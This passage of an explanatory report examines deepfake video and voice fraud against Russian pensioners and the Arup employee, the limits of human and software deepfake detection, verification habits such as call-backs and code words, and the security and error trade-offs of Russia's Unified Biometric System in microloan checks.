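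For a month he withdrew money, counted it at home in front of his computer and handed it to couriers. Documents confirming receipt arrived by messenger. He also sold his car. According to Soltanova (2026), in *Разговор с «чиновником» в России обошелся в 20 миллионов рублей*, the fraudsters had promised to annul the sale but stopped responding once they had the money.

The reports do not make clear whether the official's face was live or recorded, or how the prosecutors knew that it was a deepfake. RT's *В Москве пенсионер отдал мошенникам более 20 млн рублей после видеозвонков* (2026) refers to image substitution during video calls, which could describe either a live swap or a recording played into the call. The man presumably counted the cash at his computer so that someone could watch, which would require live video from him but not from the fraudsters.

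### What the video added

Fraudsters in Moscow routinely use the accusation of financing crime as a pretext, often without any reported deepfake. The city's prosecutors described three such cases in the same summer.

AGN Moskva's *Столичного пенсионера обманули на 4 млн руб. во время участия в видеоконференции* describes an 88-year-old man who followed an emailed link to a video conference and saw a supposed law-enforcement officer. AGN Moskva's *Более 16 млн руб. выманили мошенники у столичного пенсионера за 10 дней* describes a 70-year-old who dealt with several fake officials by phone and messenger. When bank staff repeatedly asked whether fraudsters were influencing him, he gave the answers he had been taught. Khudikova's (2026) *Московский пенсионер лишился 31 млн рублей за полгода общения с лжесиловиками* reports the largest loss, that of an 89-year-old.

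| Victim's age | How the fraudsters appeared | Period | Loss in roubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Deepfake of a senior official on video | A month | 20.6 million |
| 88 | "Officer" in a video conference, no deepfake mentioned | Not given | Over 4 million |
| 70 | Phone and messenger, no video mentioned | Just over 10 days | 16.8 million |
| 89 | "Officer", no video mentioned | Six months | 31.5 million |

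Other victims lost more money, or lost it faster, than the man who saw the fake official in the deepfake case. The 70-year-old lost up to 1.7 million roubles a day, more than twice his rate. These figures can't show that the video made no difference, because a victim's loss depends heavily on how much he had saved, and the prosecutors described only frauds that worked. The video may have helped most by persuading people who would otherwise have hung up, but nobody has published success rates for calls with and without it.

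Scammers also do not need a deepfake when the victim does not know what the caller should look like. The 88-year-old had presumably never met the officer he expected to see, so any confident stranger could have played the part. The case of the head of a state body is less clear, because the victim may have known the face from the news.

The Arup employee presumably knew what the chief financial officer looked like, and already suspected the message. The video call seems to have overcome that suspicion, which the fraudsters could not easily have done in writing. This rests largely on the account of the employee, who had a reason to stress how convincing the fake was after sending away HK$200 million. Even so, the case is the better evidence that a faked face can change a victim's mind.

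In both frauds the video was a small part of the deception. The fraudsters announced the meeting in advance, demanded secrecy and sent messages afterwards to keep the payments going. The Arup employee eventually checked with headquarters. The Moscow pensioner could have phoned the state body himself, but the threat of punishment gave him a strong reason not to.

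## Detecting a fake and checking the caller another way

The employee at Arup could have stopped the fraud by noticing that the video was fake or by ringing the finance chief before sending any money. The Interior Ministry recommends calling the person to check. People are unreliable at spotting fakes, and how well software detects them depends heavily on whether the fake resembles those it was trained on.

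### Can people recognise a generated face?

In 2025 MWS AI, the AI arm of the Russian mobile operator MTS, showed 1,600 adults ten photographs, four of them AI-generated, and asked which were real. According to MWS AI's *Over 60% of Russians Cannot Tell a Deepfake Picture from a Real One*, three of the four came from a system that specialises in human faces, and between 62% and 81% of people took each of these for a real photograph (the company also gives the highest figure as 80%). The fourth came from a general-purpose model working from a written description, and 76% of people correctly called it a fake.

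The results don't fully support the title. The company reported answers picture by picture, so we can't tell how many people failed at the task as a whole. About 40% of the answers across all four fakes were right, but that average depends on the mix of pictures and would have been lower if all four had been specialised faces.

People also did badly on the genuine photographs. A majority recognised only three of the six as real. This resembles the growing suspicion of real voices that Müller and Choong found.

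People did better in a larger experiment by Microsoft. TechSpot reported that 12,500 people around the world judged 287,000 images and were right about 63% of the time. Microsoft took its pictures from stock photo libraries and several AI models, so its fakes were probably more varied than the four portraits in the smaller experiment. As far as the reports show, neither experiment used a face the viewer knew, so the results are more relevant to invented online profiles than to a video call from a fake son.

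MWS AI added that a VisionLabs detector had identified all four generated images, but it gave no result for the six real photographs. This is weak evidence that the detector works, because a program that labelled every picture a fake would also have identified all four.

### Visible signs of a fake

Safety leaflets often list signs of a fake, such as rare blinking, lips out of sync with the words, blurred edges around the hair, or a face lit differently from the room. Some fakes do show these signs, but better software removes them. MWS AI says that face generators now imitate skin texture, symmetry and the transition from light to shadow.

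Trained analysts still use some of these signs. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), seven analysts labelled media from the internet as real or fake, and one of their main tests for video was whether the mouth matched the sound. But they also searched for the original footage and read fact-checkers' reports, and they could answer "unknown". When the team leader reviewed a sample of their work, the leader's label still differed from the analyst's for 6.6% of the videos. A common mistake was to confuse an innocently dubbed video with one in which AI had changed the mouth.

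Someone on a video call has only a few seconds to decide whether it is fake, and no original footage to compare it with. Blurred edges and lips that lag behind the speech can be signs of a deepfake, but a poor connection causes them too, so a fraudster can blame the connection. An obvious fault is still a good reason to end the call, but the caller can't be trusted just because the picture looks clean.

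### What detection software measures

A detector looks for measurable traces that generation leaves in a recording. It does not identify the speaker or assess whether the request makes sense. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes a common design in which one part turns the sound into numerical features and a second part uses them to sort recordings into real and fake. Developers train the system on labelled examples of both.

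The traces that reveal a fake are often inaudible. Many speech generators build the final sound with a neural codec, a program that compresses sound and then reconstructs it, and King notes that most of the best detectors rely on the faint marks this process leaves. Detectors can also rely on misleading cues. In two older test collections, genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the start and end than fake ones, so a program could do well partly by measuring silence.

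The detector's output is a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. If a higher score means "more likely fake", then at a threshold *t*:

miss rate(*t*) = fakes scoring below *t* / all fakes

false-alarm rate(*t*) = genuine recordings scoring *t* or more / all genuine recordings

Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through, and lowering it does the opposite. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally frequent. At that threshold, a detector with an EER of 5% misses 5 in every 100 fakes and wrongly flags 5 in every 100 genuine recordings. A detector with an EER of 50% is no better than guessing at random.

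The equal error rate (EER) is useful for comparing detectors, but it makes them look slightly more accurate than they would be in use. Researchers find the threshold at which the rates of missed fakes and false alarms are equal after seeing the right answers, whereas a bank or phone company has to set its threshold beforehand.

### A benchmark for voices

ASVspoof is a series of competitions for detecting fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which used recordings of volunteers reading audiobooks on many different devices. Earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in a specially quiet room. The final test contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes from 16 kinds of attack, none of which appeared in the training material. The organisers also passed many recordings through the kinds of compression that phones and messaging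 apps use.

The contributors who made the fakes could try them on stand-in detectors and adjust them, which made the test harder. Two detectors that had done well in earlier years had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry trained only on the competition's own data reached 8.61%, and the best result when entrants could use outside data and large speech models was 2.59%.

The choice of threshold also matters. The organisers calculated that the winning system would have accepted every fake at a threshold fixed in advance. Its scores ranked the recordings very well but were on the wrong scale. This can be fixed, but a buyer who looked only at the 2.59% would not know about the problem.

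### A benchmark for video

Chandra and colleagues built their test from 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media or of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

The researchers measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The three freely available video detectors had scored 0.96, 0.95 and 0.87 on the collections their developers used. On the new videos they scored 0.63, 0.51 and 0.50, so two of the three did little or no better than guessing. The researchers report an average fall of 50% for video, although these figures give about 41%.

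Commercial products did better, with a top accuracy of 78% on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the analysts had consulted commercial detectors when labelling some of the audio. Retraining the best free video detector on part of the collection raised its accuracy to 75%, so much of the companies' advantage may come from their training data.

None of this research tested live calls. The videos were mostly clips from the internet, and accuracy was 31% lower on those that mixed real and fake faces. A faked conference with one real participant might be similarly hard to judge, but that is a guess.

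### Newer results and unfamiliar fakes

Image detectors have improved since then. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, 2025) retuned a simple free detector and reached 81% accuracy on Chandra and colleagues' images, almost level with the best commercial product. In a talk about a 2026 competition for image detectors, Dmitriy Vatolin of Moscow State University said that detectors often become too closely fitted to particular generators. His team tried more than 40 kinds of distortion and found that accuracy fell sharply as the distortion grew stronger. The team was still only planning a competition for video. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), fully generated video is the newest area for these tests.

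*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 detectors of fake speech on 14 test collections. The best commercial system had an average equal error rate (EER) of 3.05%, and the best free one 13.84%. One free detector had an EER of 0.82% on the 2019 competition it was trained for and 43% on clips of public figures from the internet.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, set an even harder test, using 24,529 short clips of 180 public figures from seven social platforms, in 14 languages. All 11 detectors had equal error rates between 40% and 50%, including one that had scored 0.15% on the 2019 test. Changing the training data helped, but the best result was still 27.65%.

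A commercial detector has since achieved a much lower error rate on these clips than any Li and colleagues found. Its maker, Neural Defend, published the results in November 2026. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report an equal error rate (EER) of 11.05% on the clips. That is still about 80 times the detector's EER on the ASVspoof 5 competition recordings, which was 0.14%, with 521 mistakes in 680,774 recordings.

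This collection has too few Russian fakes to show much about how well detectors work in Russian, except that a good result in English does not guarantee one in Russian. There are only 44, totalling roughly three minutes of speech, and they may have come from very few videos. At its normal setting, Neural Defend's detector caught only 22.7% of them, although it flagged no genuine Russian speech. An older free detector that did badly overall had an EER of 9.1% on Russian, against 28.5% for Neural Defend's.

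Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, argue that more training data cannot fully solve the problem because there are too many combinations of conditions to cover. Ten kinds of phone, ten kinds of compression, ten languages and ten speech generators make 10,000 combinations, and one new generator adds another 1,000. When they regrouped earlier test results by year, errors were low for generators from 2019 and 2021 but rose sharply for those from 2024. Detectors also did worse on meetings, interviews and social media clips than on people reading aloud. This is a problem for fraud prevention because a caller posing as a relative and asking for money speaks conversationally.

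Their argument may be slightly too pessimistic. The newest commercial results show that a detector can handle many conditions at once, and King suggests focusing more on what genuine speech is like instead of trying to collect every kind of fake. But King expects new generation methods to remain a basic problem and says every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

### Compressed phone audio

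Phone networks discard part of the sound to save capacity, including some of the traces a detector needs. In *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026), a detector trained without compressed speech had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.97% on uncompressed speech, 32.45% on speech sent over the ordinary telephone network and 41.85% on speech compressed with GSM, an older mobile standard. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) reports a rise from 9.5% to 23.5% for a much simpler detector.

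Compression hardly affects other detectors. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), the equal error rate (EER) on ASVspoof 5 stayed between 2.88% and 4.48% whatever the compression. It varied more between kinds of fake, from 0.48% to 7.74%. Selvarajan and colleagues report an EER of 0.13% for the kind of compression used on older mobile calls.

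| Detector | Easier condition | EER | Harder condition | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free detector tested by Li and colleagues | 2019 competition | 0.15% | Social media, 14 languages | 49.4% |
| Selvarajan and colleagues | ASVspoof 5 | 0.14% | The same social media clips | 11.05% |
| Detector trained without compressed speech | No compression | 3.97% | GSM | 41.85% |
| Sukhdeve and colleagues | Matching conditions | 9.5% | Unfamiliar compression | 23.5% |
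| Detector with a shared encoder | Best compression type | 2.88% | Worst compression type | 4.48% |

Developers therefore seem able to largely solve the problem of ordinary phone compression. It is less clear whether they can do the same for neural codecs, because a genuine internet call may pass through one and pick up the same marks as a fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that these codecs sharply worsened detection. Detectors trained to look for codec marks did worst and flagged more genuine speech as fake.

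Live calls are also harder to check. Most detectors are designed for complete recordings, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), but a warning during a call has to come while the caller is still talking.

### Why most alarms would be false

When fakes are rare, a good detector has the same problem as a human listener. Suppose 100 calls in every million are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of the genuine calls.

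| | Fake calls | Genuine calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 19,998 | 20,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 979,902 | 979,907 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 20,093 alarms, 95 are right, or under 0.5%, so a call that sets one off is still probably genuine. After a few false alarms on calls from their own family, most people would presumably start ignoring them.

The false-alarm rate is almost the only reason so small a share of alarms are right. Catching all 100 fakes instead of 95 would barely change that share. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine call in 10,500. Selvarajan and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged about one genuine recording in 630 on ASVspoof 5, and about one in 23 on the social media clips.

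Competitions usually assume that fakes are much more common. The main ranking in ASVspoof 5 used this formula, in which a lower cost is better:

cost = β × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine voice. This makes β equal to 0.1 × 0.95/0.05, or 1.9. With 100 fakes in a million calls and the same weighting, β would be about 1,000. A system tuned for the competition would therefore raise far too many false alarms on ordinary calls.

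A detector is more useful when there is already reason to suspect a call. If a bank could narrow the million calls down to 10,000 that involved an urgent transfer, and all 100 fakes were among them, the same detector would raise 95 true alarms and 198 false ones. About a third of the alarms would be right, enough to justify a phone call from the bank. Berisha and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, using detectors to prompt further checks and not as the sole basis for important decisions.

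The Interior Ministry has also proposed detectors for messengers and smartphones, according to Vadim Ferenets in the magazine Bankovskoye Obozreniye (2026). If these detectors ran on every call, the base-rate problem would fully apply.

### The call-back check

The alternative is to stop studying the caller and contact the person they claim to be. For a request that seems to come from a relative or a manager, the check has four steps:

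1. End the call or stop replying to the messages. There is no need to accuse anyone or explain.
2. Ring the person on a number you already had, such as one saved in your phone months ago. For a bank, use the number printed on the card.
3. Ask about the request itself: "Did you just ask me for 10,000 roubles?" A general chat about how they are may not settle it.
4. If the sum is large, bring in a second person before paying. In a family this might be another relative, and in a company someone who must also approve the transfer.

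Calling the son's saved number works as a check because faking his face or voice gives the fraudster no control over his phone. The call normally goes to him, however good the imitation is. A new speech generator can quickly make a detector out of date, but it does not change where the call goes. The check also catches frauds that involve no AI, such as a text message from a stranger who claims to have a new number.

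False alarms also matter much less here. If the son really did ask for money, he confirms it, and the check has taken them both a couple of minutes. If a detector wrongly flags his voice, his mother still has to resolve the doubt, probably by calling him.

The Zeya and Arup cases give some support for checking the caller another way. In both, contact with the real people exposed the fraud too late, and the same contact a few days earlier would probably have prevented the losses. No controlled trial seems to have measured how many frauds this habit prevents, so the case for it rests mainly on how it works.

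Calling back confirms who made the request, but a real manager can pass on a fraudulent invoice in good faith. A second person who has not spent an hour under pressure may notice that the request itself is odd. Arup's employee made 15 transfers, and a colleague with the power to stop the first would have been a useful safeguard even if nobody had doubted the video.

### How the check fails

When people call back to check a caller, the most common weakness is likely to be the number they dial. In January 2026 Stanislav Kuznetsov, deputy chairman of the board of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, described a scam in which victims call the fraudsters. According to www1.ru's *Sberbank Warns of New Callback Scam*, victims first receive a message asking them to call back about a supposedly real situation. Kuznetsov linked the scheme to new restrictions on calls in messengers, which had presumably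 made it harder for fraudsters to call people directly. He said the bank was successfully preventing such attacks but gave no figures.

This scam is particularly tricky because it resembles the official advice to call back. A person who follows that advice may feel safer after dialling, even though the fraudster chose the number. The source of the number is what matters. If the organisation is unfamiliar, they have to find the number independently, for example on its official website, and not through a link in the message.

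Checking through a hijacked account fails in a similar way. If a friend in Zeya had replied in the chat to ask "Is this really you?", the question would have gone to the thieves. An ordinary phone call would have reached the woman herself, unless criminals had also taken over her phone number. In that case, the friend would have needed to reach her through a relative or in person.

General advice to "verify" a request can miss this distinction. HSE, a university in Moscow, tells people to be wary of messages that ask for money or seem to come from a colleague, friend or relative, and to verify the information before acting. The advice is sensible, but a reader could follow it by messaging the hijacked account.

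Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the victim may know about the check and decide not to make it. The threat of punishment in the Moscow deepfake case and the confidential business at Arup discouraged the victims from checking. Victims who have been coached can also get past a bank's questions.

The best defence is probably to agree on rules before any call arrives. A family can decide that nobody sends a large sum without telling one particular person, and that an order to keep quiet is a reason to call that person. A company can go further and set its payment system to block large transfers until two people approve them. An employee who believes a fraudster's story about a secret deal then can't send the money alone, as they could if the rule were voluntary.

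### Family code words

Like the call-back check, the code word that the Smolensk prosecutors suggest is as useful against a good fake as against a poor one. Even a perfect copy of a daughter's voice does not give the scammer a word she has never said in a recording or written in a message. Berisha and colleagues include such challenges, which require the right response from the caller, among the measures that attackers cannot easily fake.

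That argument is theoretical, and evidence from real families is lacking. Relatives have to remember a code word through months or years without using it, and then one of them has to think to ask for it while frightened. The fraudster can say that there is no time, or that the daughter is too shaken to remember it. Someone who asks for the word but stays on the line may still give in to the pressure.

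A code word also works only if the family keeps it where a fraudster can't find it. If someone sends it in the family chat, anyone who later takes over one of the accounts could read it.

A code word is most useful when the call-back check isn't possible, for instance when a relative says they have lost their phone and are calling from someone else's. Giving the right word is then decent evidence that the caller is genuine. If the caller doesn't know it, it is safest to hang up and try to reach the relative through someone who may be with them.

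## Russia's Unified Biometric System

The Unified Biometric System is Russia's state database of face and voice records, used for automated face checks. These checks have to accept or reject whoever is at the camera within seconds, usually from the picture alone, whereas a person who doubts a call can hang up and ring back on a saved number. The Interior Ministry did not name the system in its November warning, but anyone who could reliably fool it could impersonate other people at many services.

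### Who uses it

The Centre for Biometric Technologies runs the system and works out its security requirements with the digital development ministry. By October 2026 it held records of 55 million people, more than a third of the population, who had used it for 450 million transactions. Tatyana Skvortsova, a department director at the ministry, gave these figures at a forum, as Tatyana Samusenko (2026) reported in Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

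Enrolled people can use their face to pay in shops and on public transport, rent a scooter, or prove their age. Skvortsova counted more than 53 possible uses. Some were still small, such as ordering energy drinks, which customers had done about 15,000 times. Around 200,000 parcel pick-up points can also check a customer's age through the messenger MAX.

Russians made almost 100 million biometric payments in the first half of 2026, worth more than 75 billion roubles, according to Prime's *В ЦБТ рассказали о платежах по биометрии в России в 2026 году* (2026). The average payment was about 750 roubles, so a fraudster would gain little from getting a single false payment through.

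Loans and signatures are a bigger risk. In June the digital ministry drafted a decree that would let people obtain financial services and qualified electronic signatures remotely using only the Gosuslugi Biometriya mobile app, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Использование биометрии при предоставлении финуслуг онлайн расширят* (2026). Because these signatures have the legal force of handwritten ones, someone who obtained a qualified signature in another person's name could sign contracts as that person.

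### From a face to a decision

When a customer enrols in the Unified Biometric System at a bank branch, an employee checks their passport, a camera photographs their face and a microphone records their voice. Software turns the photograph and the recording into separate templates, which are lists of numbers like the speaker embedding used in voice cloning.

Linking each face to the right name matters as much as the quality of the picture. If a fraudster enrolled with someone else's passport, the system would store the fraudster's face under the victim's name, and later checks would accept the fraudster without any deepfake. In July, RIA Novosti reported that Russia would create a mechanism to rule out "substitution of biometrics" by fraudsters. The phrase could cover false enrolment as well as a fake shown to the camera.

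When Anna later applies for a loan online, a typical check has five steps:

1. Her phone's camera takes a new picture or a short video.
2. A liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the phone.
3. Software turns the new picture into a template.
4. It compares this template with the one on record and calculates a similarity score.
5. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system reports a match. The service may then ask for further confirmation, such as a code.

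The order can vary, and some systems check for liveness throughout. The centre has said that its system makes the comparison, tests for a live person and uses extra confirmation in "sensitive" cases.

According to RT's *Эксперт* (2026), the centre's deputy head, Vladislav Svyatik, said in December that the lender receives only confirmation of a match and that the centre stores the records in encrypted form. This limits what criminals could steal by hacking a lender. It offers less protection against deepfakes, because a fraudster can make one from a photo on social media without access to the stored records.

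### Two kinds of error

Two pictures of the same person never produce identical templates, because the light, the angle and the face itself change. Two different people can also look alike to the software. Wherever the threshold *t* is set, some comparisons will therefore come out wrong:

false match rate(*t*) = comparisons of different people scoring *t* or more / all comparisons of different people

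false non-match rate(*t*) = comparisons of the same person scoring below *t* / all comparisons of the same person

The system makes a false match when it accepts a stranger as Anna, and a false non-match when it rejects Anna herself. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Deepfake detectors have the same kind of trade-off between their two types of error.

A hypothetical system shows how steep the trade-off can be. Suppose its scores average 0.10 for different people and 0.70 for the same person, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10.

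| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.500 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.575 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9 |

Good face recognition does much better than this, mainly because it keeps the two groups of scores further apart. If better pictures and software raised the same-person scores to around 0.90, a threshold of 0.575 would turn away only about 1 genuine customer in 1,700, with no increase in false matches. Poor recordings lower the same-person scores, so the system turns away more genuine customers at the same threshold.

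The best threshold depends on what the check protects. Customers made 100 million payments in the first half of 2026, averaging 750 roubles each. If 1% of genuine attempts had failed, there would have been about a million failures, annoying many customers over small purchases. A lender has more to lose from a false match and can reasonably ask an applicant to try again.

### One comparison or many

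Anna's loan application gives her name, so the system only has to compare her face with one record. If the false match rate is one in a million, a stranger who applies in her name has a one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident.

The risk grows when the system has to search many records to find out who someone is. For a false match rate *p* and *N* records of other people, the chance of at least one false match is:

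P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With *p* at one in a million and 10,000 records, P is about 1%. With all 55 million records, each search would produce an average of about 55 false matches. Reducing the chance of a false match to 1% at that scale would require a far stricter threshold, with a false match rate of about one in 5.5 billion. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is too optimistic for twins and close relatives.

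Some everyday uses, such as paying for the metro by face, probably require a search, because passengers presumably don't type in a name at the gate. Prime reported in July that passengers outside Moscow had already paid for more than two million rides this way. An operator can keep the search small by including only people who have signed up for the service.

Under Russian loan rules, "identification" means any check that establishes who a customer is. In technical terms, comparing a named applicant with one record is biometric authentication.

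### Why a deepfake is a different problem

A false match rate of one in a million means that when strangers show the camera their own faces, the system wrongly matches them to someone else about once in a million comparisons. This rate doesn't measure protection against deepfake fraud, because a good deepfake shows the camera the enrolled person's face and so scores like a genuine match.

In the invented system, a fake that scored as well as a real picture of Anna would pass the strictest threshold in the table about 89% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would stop half of the fakes but also turn away half of the genuine customers. Makers of face-swapping software can aim for a high score directly, as Luo and colleagues did by training their system against a face-recognition model.

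The liveness check therefore has to do most of the work, whether the fraudster holds a fake up to the camera (a presentation attack) or feeds it into the system in place of the camera's signal (an injection attack). The chance that a single attempt succeeds is roughly:

P(success) = P(passes liveness) × P(matches, given that it passed) × P(passes any further confirmation, given both)

If 2% of fakes passed the liveness check and 90% of those matched, 1.8% of attempts would succeed without further confirmation. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be nearly 9%. It therefore helps to limit the number of attempts and to require a final confirmation that the fraudster can't produce from a recording.

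### The ministry's warning and the operator's reply

On 2 September, two months before the ministry's warning, the centre's press office told RIA Novosti that a malicious app might gain access to messages, confirmation codes and bank accounts on a phone. But it said that access to the camera or microphone did not give access to records in the Unified Biometric System, and that a copied recording was not a universal "digital key".

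The centre argued mainly that the liveness check distinguishes a live person from a photo, a recording or a "digital substitution". It accepted that criminals can use photos and voice samples to make deepfakes and deceive people, but said these samples do not "by themselves" give access to services that use biometrics.

The mention of digital substitution suggests that the check is also meant to stop the newly generated fakes the ministry was warning about. But the centre gave no test results, error rates or count of attempted attacks. Its explanation of how the system should work is reasonable, but a bank deciding how much to rely on the system would need to know what share of good fakes get through, preferably as measured by an outside laboratory.

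Zulfiya Kakhrumanova, deputy chair of the Bank of Russia, said in October that biometrics was the most secure way to identify people, according to RIA Novosti. It may well be more secure than codes sent by text message, which a frightened victim can read out to a caller, but it could still be vulnerable to deepfakes.

No confirmed case of a deepfake getting past the Unified Biometric System seems to be public. This is some evidence that the system isn't failing on a large scale, because an easy and reliable way around it would probably have left many people with loans they never took out. It is much weaker evidence against isolated failures, because a bank has little reason to publicize a successful attack and a victim may never find out how a fraudster passed the check.

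### The microloan rule

Online microloans will be an important test of the system. Microfinance organisations lend small sums, usually for short periods and at high interest, and they made more than 91% of their consumer loans online in 2025. A thief who impersonates someone may be able to take out a loan in that person's name and leave them with the debt.

The biometric check for these loans has two start dates, although many reports give only March 2027. Microfinance companies, generally the larger lenders, have had to identify new online customers through the Unified Biometric System since 1 March 2026. The smaller microcredit companies must do so from 1 March 2027, according to Kommersant's *Потеря лица* (2026). In May the Bank of Russia said it would take no supervisory action against microfinance companies that broke the rule before 1 January 2027. Lenders that don't comply can face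 fines of up to hundreds of thousands of roubles, and the Bank can remove them from the state register, which bars them from lending.

Svyatik said the check would strengthen protection against people who apply with someone else's documents or through a hacked Gosuslugi account. RT also reported that customers could still borrow at a lender's office without biometrics.

The rule could prevent a good deal of fraud even if the liveness check sometimes fails, because a thief who once needed only a passport scan or a stolen password would also need a convincing live fake of the victim. Some thieves would manage that, but many would presumably look for an easier target.

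It would give much less protection to people whom fraudsters persuade to borrow. The Moscow pensioners who handed over their savings acted in person, believing they were helping officials. A victim who believed the same thing could apply for a loan, look into the camera and pass every check honestly. To prevent the fraud, a lender would have to notice something odd about the loan itself, or delay the payment long enough for the borrower to talk to somebody.

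### Face without voice

The rules originally required lenders to check the borrower's voice as well as their face. In August the National Council of the Financial Market, an industry body, asked the Bank of Russia to accept a face check alone, according to BFM.ru's *РБК* (2026). The council cited technical difficulties and poor-quality voice recordings, Kommersant reported.

By 1 October the Bank and the digital ministry had agreed, as the lenders wanted, that a face record alone would be enough for online loans from November. This would substantially increase the number of customers with suitable records in the system, according to Kommersant's *Право без голоса* (2026). Many of the 55 million people enrolled therefore presumably have no usable voice record.

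How much protection the system loses by dropping voice depends on who is trying to get in. A second biometric helps a great deal against a stranger who happens to resemble Anna. If the false match rate is one in a million for faces and one in a thousand for voices, and the errors are independent, only one stranger in a billion would pass both checks.

The extra check also rejects more genuine customers. If the face check wrongly rejects 2% of them and the voice check 5%, the two together reject:

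1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%

Poor voice recordings would make this worse, which is an argument for the lenders' request, particularly since accidental matches are already so rare with the face alone.

When a fraudster targets Anna specifically, a second biometric helps only if it is hard to obtain or imitate.

| What the fraudster has | What a voice check adds |
|---|---|
| A scan of Anna's passport | Quite a lot, since the scan contains no voice |
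| A video of Anna talking | Less, since one clip supplies both face and voice |
| Her hijacked messenger account, with photos and voice messages | Less, for the same reason |
| Anna herself, deceived into applying | Nothing |

Even with samples of a person's face and voice, a fraudster has to produce two fakes that both pass. If 2% of fake faces pass and half of the accompanying fake voices do too, requiring both cuts the success rate from 2% to 1%. But the two results may not be independent. A fraudster who can feed false video into an app might be able to feed in false sound the same way, and the voice check could then add almost no protection.

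Asking the applicant to say random words stops someone who only has old recordings. It is less useful against voice cloning, which can produce new words on demand. A system that accepted either the face or the voice would be weaker still, because a fraudster could fake whichever was easier.

Dropping the voice check probably reduces protection only slightly against a well-prepared deepfake, but somewhat more against a thief with only a passport scan. It also makes the system depend almost entirely on the face's liveness check, which makes the lack of published results more concerning. Confirmation on a device that the real customer controls might be a better addition than the voice check, provided the customer doesn't read the code out to a caller.

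### Borrowers who don't get through

The lenders' bigger complaint is that the system turns away too many customers. An unnamed financial-market source told Kommersant that in tests with real applicants, 7.2% of those who went through the Unified Biometric System got a loan contract, compared with 76% of those who used the usual channel.

Failed face comparisons do not account for all of this fall of more than 90%. Some applicants will not have enrolled, and others may have given up when asked to use another app or may not have wanted a biometric check. A few may have been fraudsters, whom the check is supposed to stop. If missing records were the only reason for the fall, fewer than one in ten of the applicants who would normally have got a loan would have had a suitable record. That seems low when more than a third of the population has enrolled, so there were probably other problems too.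 If the tests required a voice, the switch to the face alone should help.

The source also has an interest in the result, since lenders want more time. On 23 November the National Council of the Financial Market asked the Bank of Russia to postpone supervisory measures until 1 January 2028. It argued that the operator still had to make technical improvements and that lenders would then have to adapt to them. According to Vedomosti's *Т-банк попросил продлить для МФО мораторий на биометрию* (2026), T-Bank, a large online bank, also asked for an extension and warned that the microloan market would otherwise collapse.

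The centre replied in December that its infrastructure had been ready on time, which the lenders dispute, Vedomosti reported. Both sides may have contributed to the delay. In late June, almost four months after the rule took effect for the larger companies, the newspaper had reported that lenders were beginning to set up biometric checks. Most large lenders planned both to connect directly and to use outside platforms.

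The number of active microloan contracts had its largest fall in six years in the second quarter of 2026, and analysts linked the market's troubles to the biometric law, according to Kommersant's *На микрофинансовом рынке во втором квартале установлены антирекорды за последние шесть лет* (2026). The link is uncertain because the Bank had suspended enforcement early in that quarter, so lenders could keep using their old checks without risking their place on the register. They may still have become more cautious in anticipation of the rule.

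Ilya Kochetkov, who heads the Bank of Russia's department for non-bank lending, said in September that some customers would leave microfinance organisations and might turn to illegal lenders. He said the main difficulties were the cost to lenders and the need to get more people into the database, according to Vesti's *Часть клиентов МФО могут уйти в тень из-за биометрии, заявили в ЦБ РФ* (2026). The council also warned in its letter that customers might turn to illegal lenders, adding that demand for small loans would not disappear along with the legal ones. It cited a forecast that more than a quarter of microfinance organisations would close by the end of 2027, partly because of the cost of the new technology.

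A borrower who can't pass the check, or doesn't want to enrol, may end up with a lender that ignores the legal limits on interest and debt collection. Nobody seems to have measured this harm yet. But another year's delay would leave more people exposed to thieves who borrow with stolen documents. Enrolling more people and fixing the failed checks would reduce both problems, whereas lowering the match threshold would let in more borrowers but produce more false matches. The Bank said it would consider the council's letter.

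## How face checks have been beaten and how they are tested

The operator of Russia's Unified Biometric System has published no results for its liveness check, but police and prosecutors in China, Hong Kong and Vietnam have described frauds in which criminals got past similar checks. Their methods varied, and a laboratory test may cover only one.

### Presentation and injection attacks

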